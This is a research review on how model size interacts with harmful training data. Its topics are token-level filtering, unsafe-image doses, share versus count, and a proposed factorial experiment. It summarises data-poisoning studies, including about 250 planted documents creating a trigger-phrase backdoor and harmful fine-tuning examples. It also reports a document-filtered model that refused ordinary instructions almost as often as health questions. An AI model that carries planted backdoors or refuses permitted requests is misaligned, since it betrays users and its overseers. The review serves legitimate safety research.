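Size and data interact when the effect of a change in the data depends on the size of the model. The simplest equation that allows for this is

score = a + b log N + c p + d p log N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, p is the share of harmful text in percentage points, and the logarithm is to base 10. If the score is AUROC, a is the AUROC of a 1B model trained on clean text, since log 1 is 0. A tenfold increase in size adds b on clean text, and each percentage point of harmful text adds c at 1B. At any other size, a percentage point of harmful text adds

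c + d log N

so d sets how much the benefit of harmful text changes with each tenfold increase in size. The table uses invented values, with a = 0.70, b = 0.08 and c = 0.01.

| Model | Clean corpus | 4% harmful, d = 0 | 4% harmful, d = −0.01 | 4% harmful, d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 100B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The 1B row is the same in all three cases, so the results of an experiment at 1B would favor keeping the harmful text in each. At 100B, keeping it is right if d is 0 or 0.005 and wrong if d is −0.01. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment gives a dose curve only for 1B models, so it can't show which case applies.

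The interaction also changes the apparent effect of size. With d = −0.01, a tenfold increase in size adds 0.08 on the clean corpus but only 0.04 on the mixed one. Two model families could therefore improve with size at different rates because their corpora differ.

Some interactions depend on the scale used for the score. Suppose harmful text cuts a small model's error from 0.20 to 0.16 and a large model's from 0.05 to 0.04. AUROC rises by 0.04 in the small model and 0.01 in the large one, which looks like a negative d. But both errors fell by a fifth, so there is no interaction when error is measured on a logarithmic scale. A change of sign, as in the d = −0.01 column, is stronger evidence of an interaction because it appears on either scale.

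The equation also assumes that each extra percentage point has the same effect. The turning point near 10% in Li and colleagues' steering results suggests that this is unlikely to hold over a wide range.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The clearest interaction between model size and data composition in text comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

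Their filter works on single tokens, so it can remove a medical phrase from a news story and leave the rest. To find such phrases, they applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, and they kept 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above their average. Neighbouring tokens also counted if at least one medical feature was active on them, however weakly. This extended the label to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

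Running a 9B model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. On web text, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 against the original labels. They then filtered the corpus in two ways. Masking keeps the model from learning to predict the medical tokens but leaves them in its input. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

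Rathi and Radford trained models from 61M to 1.8B parameters on educational web text, with more text for the larger models. They expressed the effect of the filter as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the 1.8B model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, while removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Larger models normally learn much more medicine, and the filters removed a growing share of that gain.

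The 7,000 figure is less certain than the trend. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the 61M model used roughly 1/870 of the compute of the 1.8B model. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to rely on extending the unfiltered trend to models smaller than any in the series.

Loss on medical text is also a favourable measure of the filter, because the filter acts on that text directly. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the 1.8B models medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored around chance on two of the three tests. They lost a little accuracy in biology and none in subjects further from medicine. The smaller models were too weak for these tests even without filtering, so only the loss measurements show how the effect changes with size.

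When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off can compensate in larger models, which learn enough from the remaining text to keep most of their other abilities. The filter's sensitivity to label errors is discouraging for toxicity, where classifiers and annotators disagree more about what to remove.

The trend could also reverse in models larger than those tested. Rathi and Radford suggest that a very large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filters worked well on a 6.9B-parameter model, but the study had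 no smaller models for comparison.

### Teaching a filtered model to treat the subject with care

Rathi and Radford tested whether models that know little about a subject can still recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their 1.8B chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary instructions. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary instructions. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

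Document filtering gave a worse result. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse more requests of every kind.

Probes helped explain why token removal worked. They could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed with model size. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to detect that a word is unfamiliar. This would also explain the difference from toxicity, since most of the words that make up an insult still appear in filtered training text.

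But the filtered models did poorly at distinctions within medicine. Probes had trouble telling neurology text from infectious disease text, which they could do in the unfiltered model. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to decline a whole subject, but probably not to separate a harmful question about it from a harmless one in nearly the same words. For example, the model would tend to refuse both a hospital pharmacist and a poisoner who asked about the lethal dose of a drug.

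### Unsafe images at several doses

The best-controlled experiment on the dose of unsafe training data used image generators. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of a 1.2B-parameter model on about 8 million captioned images, varying the share that a classifier had marked unsafe. Each version was given 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 that sought unsafe images. The table shows the percentage of generated images that the same classifier marked unsafe.

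| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe output rises quickly at low doses and then levels off, so a linear function of p would fit poorly. The whole effect comes from prompts that seek unsafe images.

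The 16.6% rate at zero dose is high partly because 90% of the prompts sought unsafe images. Unsafe training images that filtering missed can't explain much of it, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when Friedrich and colleagues kept just the images that four classifiers all considered safe. It rose to 23.1% when they trained on filtered photographs and other real web images instead of synthetic ones. They conclude that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

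They also trained 3.6B models at two of the doses.

| Model | 0% unsafe | 1.2% unsafe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 points |
| 3.6B | 16.3% | 19.7% | 3.4 points |

The interaction is the difference between the last two numbers, −0.6 points. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could easily be zero. With only a threefold range of sizes, these results rule out a large interaction but not a modest one.

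These results may not transfer to text. A separate, fixed language model encoded the prompts, so enlarging the image model did not improve how prompts were interpreted. In a language model, comprehension and generation improve together. The effect was also strongest for nudity and sexual images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to the dose. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that hate and self-harm depend more on context than on specific visual details. Most fine distinctions in text also depend on context. Finally, the tests measured only what the models generated, not what they recognised or refused.

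### Share against count

A corpus can contain a small share of harmful text and still contain a lot of it. If U is the amount of harmful text and T is the total, then

U = p × T

If harmful text makes up a fixed share of the corpus, a corpus ten times as large contains ten times as much of it, whereas keeping the amount fixed cuts the share to a tenth. Larger models usually train on larger corpora, so researchers have to separate the effects of share and amount before they can attribute anything to model size.

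Friedrich and colleagues did this by changing the size of the image collection while keeping the 1.2B model.

| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |

Output follows the share. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% in the large collection and 26.2% in the small one, while an eightfold difference in count at a 1.2% share made no significant difference. (In a collection of only 100,000 images, unsafe output rose to 23.5%, perhaps because so little variety weakened the model in general.)

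Every model was trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats. A 9.6% share of unsafe images therefore amounted to about 2.5 million, against 310,000 at 1.2%. To test whether this total, rather than the share, caused the unsafe output, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. Unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

In text, at least one kind of harmful material behaves in the opposite way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied documents planted to give a model a backdoor that makes it write nonsense after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models of 600M to 13B parameters, increasing the amount of training text roughly in proportion to model size. About 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. Those 250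 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13B model's.

Whether this counts as an interaction depends on whether the planted documents are measured by share or by number. The 13B model was about 22 times as sensitive as the 600M model by share, which would give a large positive d, but model size made almost no difference by number. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still determined the outcome.

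Competition from the rest of the corpus may explain why share matters in one case and count in the other. No other document contains the trigger phrase, so extra clean text gives the model no reason to respond differently to it. Clean text does contain alternatives to nudity, insults and particular opinions, so adding more of it makes the model more likely to produce those alternatives. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which tested text favouring one of two rival names in models from 65M to 1.3B parameters, fits this account. At a given share, the base models' preferences shifted by roughly the same amount at every size. In the 65M model, a hundredfold increase in the share, from 0.001% to 0.1%, raised the shift only from 3.0 to 18.6 points.

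Ordinary abuse probably behaves more like these opinions than like a trigger phrase, so its share of the training data is likely to matter more for toxic generation. A rare coded insult could behave more like a trigger phrase, because few other documents show what it means. No one has tested either idea with models of several sizes.

### How often a fact must appear

Factual knowledge also seems to depend on how often a fact appears in the training data, and larger models may need fewer appearances. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) looked for linear representations of facts such as the largest city of a country or the instrument a musician plays. In a linear representation, one simple transformation converts the model's activations for any country into those for its largest city. The researchers tested for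 this by editing the activations for one subject and checking whether the model then gave the answer for another.

The edits worked reliably once the two names in a typical fact had appeared together often enough in the pretraining text.

| Model | Joint appearances needed, on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |

It didn't matter when in training the appearances came. Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to establish an effect of size, and GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus. A model can also know a fact without representing it in this way. Given a few examples, OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked in 44% of cases.

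With thresholds like these, the effect of a filter would depend on both model size and how often a fact appears before and after filtering. If a filter cuts a fact's appearances from 5,000 to 2,000, the 1B model loses its linear representation of the fact, while the 7B model keeps it. If the filter cuts them from 2,000 to 500 instead, the 7B model loses the representation, and the 1B model never had one. The interaction between filtering and model size therefore has opposite signs in the two cases, and an average over many facts could hide both effects.

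These thresholds concern facts, not toxicity. Whether a remark is abusive depends on who says it and how, which a count of two names appearing together does not capture. The idea is still relevant to minimal pairs that turn on a fact, such as the difference between currency and stage money. (Wu and Wei's finding that probes on larger models need fewer labels is a separate matter, because those labels train the probe and not the model.)

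### How composition changes as a corpus grows

Developers who need more text usually get it by adding new sites or relaxing their filters, so the share of harmful text can change as the corpus grows.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, measured hateful content in the captions of two public collections of web images, LAION-400M and the English part of its successor, LAION-2B-en. They ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions.

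Birhane and colleagues report this as an increase of about 12%, comparing the top of the confidence interval for the smaller collection, LAION-400M (0.304%), with the bottom of the interval for the larger one, LAION-2B-en (0.341%). The point estimates give an increase of 15%. Across the whole collections, the two rates imply about 1.2 million flagged captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en, almost seven times as many.

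Sampling error can't explain the difference, but classifier error might. Birhane and colleagues used a single classifier, and with rates this low, a slight change in how often it wrongly flags ordinary captions could produce much of the increase. The classifier also processes only captions, so it misses hateful images with neutral captions. The paper's examples include pornographic descriptions, a slogan on a T-shirt and a political headline about immigration, so the measure covers more than hate.

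The cause of the increase is also uncertain. LAION's developers kept only images whose captions matched them closely enough, and they lowered the minimum match score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible reason, and also suggest that the search for more images reached lower-quality parts of the web. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later version of the audit, repeats the second explanation. One pair of collections can't show that growth itself makes a corpus more hateful, and a developer who kept the filter fixed might find no increase.

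The same team compared two image-recognition models with identical architecture, one trained on each collection. Given portraits and eight possible labels, the model trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of Black men as criminals, while the one trained on the larger collection did so for 77%. The jump is far too large to be a simple result of a 15% rise in flagged captions, and the two models were also trained on different amounts of data.

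Model size may even reverse this effect. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2024 study of 14 models of this type. Moving to the bigger collection raised the probability of labelling Black and Latino men as criminals by 65% and 69% in some of the larger models, but lowered it in some of the smaller ones. However, this result concerns faces, and a pattern seen in only some models could be due to chance. The move also changed the amount of data along with its composition.

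### Harmful examples in later training

Size and composition can also interact in post-training. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between 0% and 2% of the 5,000 training examples (at most 100) were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The exception was Gemma 2, whose larger models appeared to be less affected.

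This evidence is broad, but the score reflects both a model's willingness to give harmful answers and its ability to write them well. A judge model gave higher marks to harmful answers that were specific and convincing, and a larger model writes more convincing answers once it stops refusing. The models' developers had also already given them safety training, which may differ by size within a family. Gemma 2 shows at least that the trend is not inevitable.

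A smaller comparison shows how much the choice of scale matters. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples, compares models trained on harmless data alone with models trained on the same data plus a small proportion of unsafe examples. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model rated unsafe in each case.

| Model | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
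|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.7%, 9.3% | 62.0%, 74.0% | 33.3%, 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.3%, 17.3% | 52.0%, 68.0% | 47.3%, 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0%, 40.7% | 62.0%, 86.0% | 56.0%, 60.0% |

The increase on XSTest is larger for the 8B Llama model than for the 1B model (24 points against 16), but the increase on JailbreakBench is slightly smaller. On ToxicChat, unsafe replies rose by more percentage points at 8B (8.7 against 6.0) but by a smaller proportion (27% against 53%). The two models come from different releases, so even the XSTest result is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

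Instruction tuning can also remove more of the effect of pretraining text in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that about 40% of the shift in preferences remained after instruction tuning in the 65M model, but less than 15% in the 709M and 1.3B models. This looks like the reverse of Bowen and colleagues' result, but both fit the idea that larger models learn faster from whatever they are trained on last, which was harmful examples in Bowen and colleagues' experiment and ordinary instructions in the propaganda experiment. If so, a difference in pretraining data could matter less in a large chat model than in its base model, and testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of how size and data interact.

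### An experiment that would separate the effects

To separate these effects, researchers would need a factorial design, in which they train models at every combination of model size and share of harmful text in the training data. A reasonable version would use four sizes (1B, 3B, 10B and 30B parameters) and four shares (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%), with three training runs of each combination, for a total of 48 models.

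The harmful text should replace equally informal harmless text from similar sites, to avoid the differences in length and style between Li and colleagues' corpora. Every model should get the same total amount of text per parameter. The researchers could separate the effect of the share of harmful text from the effect of the number of harmful documents by retraining the 3B models on half and twice as much text, once with the share fixed and once with the number fixed.

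These experiments need a separate control for repeated data. Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of safety text for a 500-million-token stage, so their model saw most of it more than once. Another copy, which they trained on a single pass through the text, kept most of the protection on XSTest's harmful prompts. They also found 196 of one benchmark's 1,000 test prompts in the training text and excluded those prompts. A study of harmful text would need the same check, because web forums may well contain the test sentences.

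All 48 models should go through the same post-training, with no adjustments for size, as in Canale's pilot, which used one recipe for models from 0.5B to 72B. A second recipe would be worth the modest extra cost, because Zhang and colleagues found that changing the fine-tuning data can reverse the effect of size on refusals. The researchers should also test every base model before post-training to see which differences post-training removes.

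The tests should use the same minimal pairs for every model. A probe and a direct question would measure recognition, and the refusal rates on the two halves of each pair would give d′. Continuations of toxic and harmless openings would measure generation separately. The tests should also include control pairs unrelated to harm, such as true and false statements about geography.

For two sizes and two doses, the interaction is

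(large model, 5% − large model, 0%) − (small model, 5% − small model, 0%)

If scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of σ and each combination is run r times, the standard error of this quantity is 2σ/√r. Using the same test pairs removes differences in difficulty between tests but doesn't reduce σ. With an assumed σ of 0.005 AUROC and three runs, the standard error is about 0.006, so the comparison could detect an interaction of about 0.012 or more. That is large, given that Longpre and colleagues' filter with a cut-off of 0.5 changed average recognition by only 0.016 in total. Fitting the equation to all 48 models at once would lower the detection limit, and harder test pairs might give larger effects.

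If compute grows with the square of model size, the 30B models would account for 89% of the total. Training them at only 0% and 5% would cut total compute by about 45% and still allow an estimate of d across the whole range. Leaving them out would save much more, but small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Canale proves that when the effort to correct a model is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast that effort grows in large ones. A score that averages several kinds of harm could show a similar pattern, with the kind that changes fastest with size becoming visible only in the largest models.
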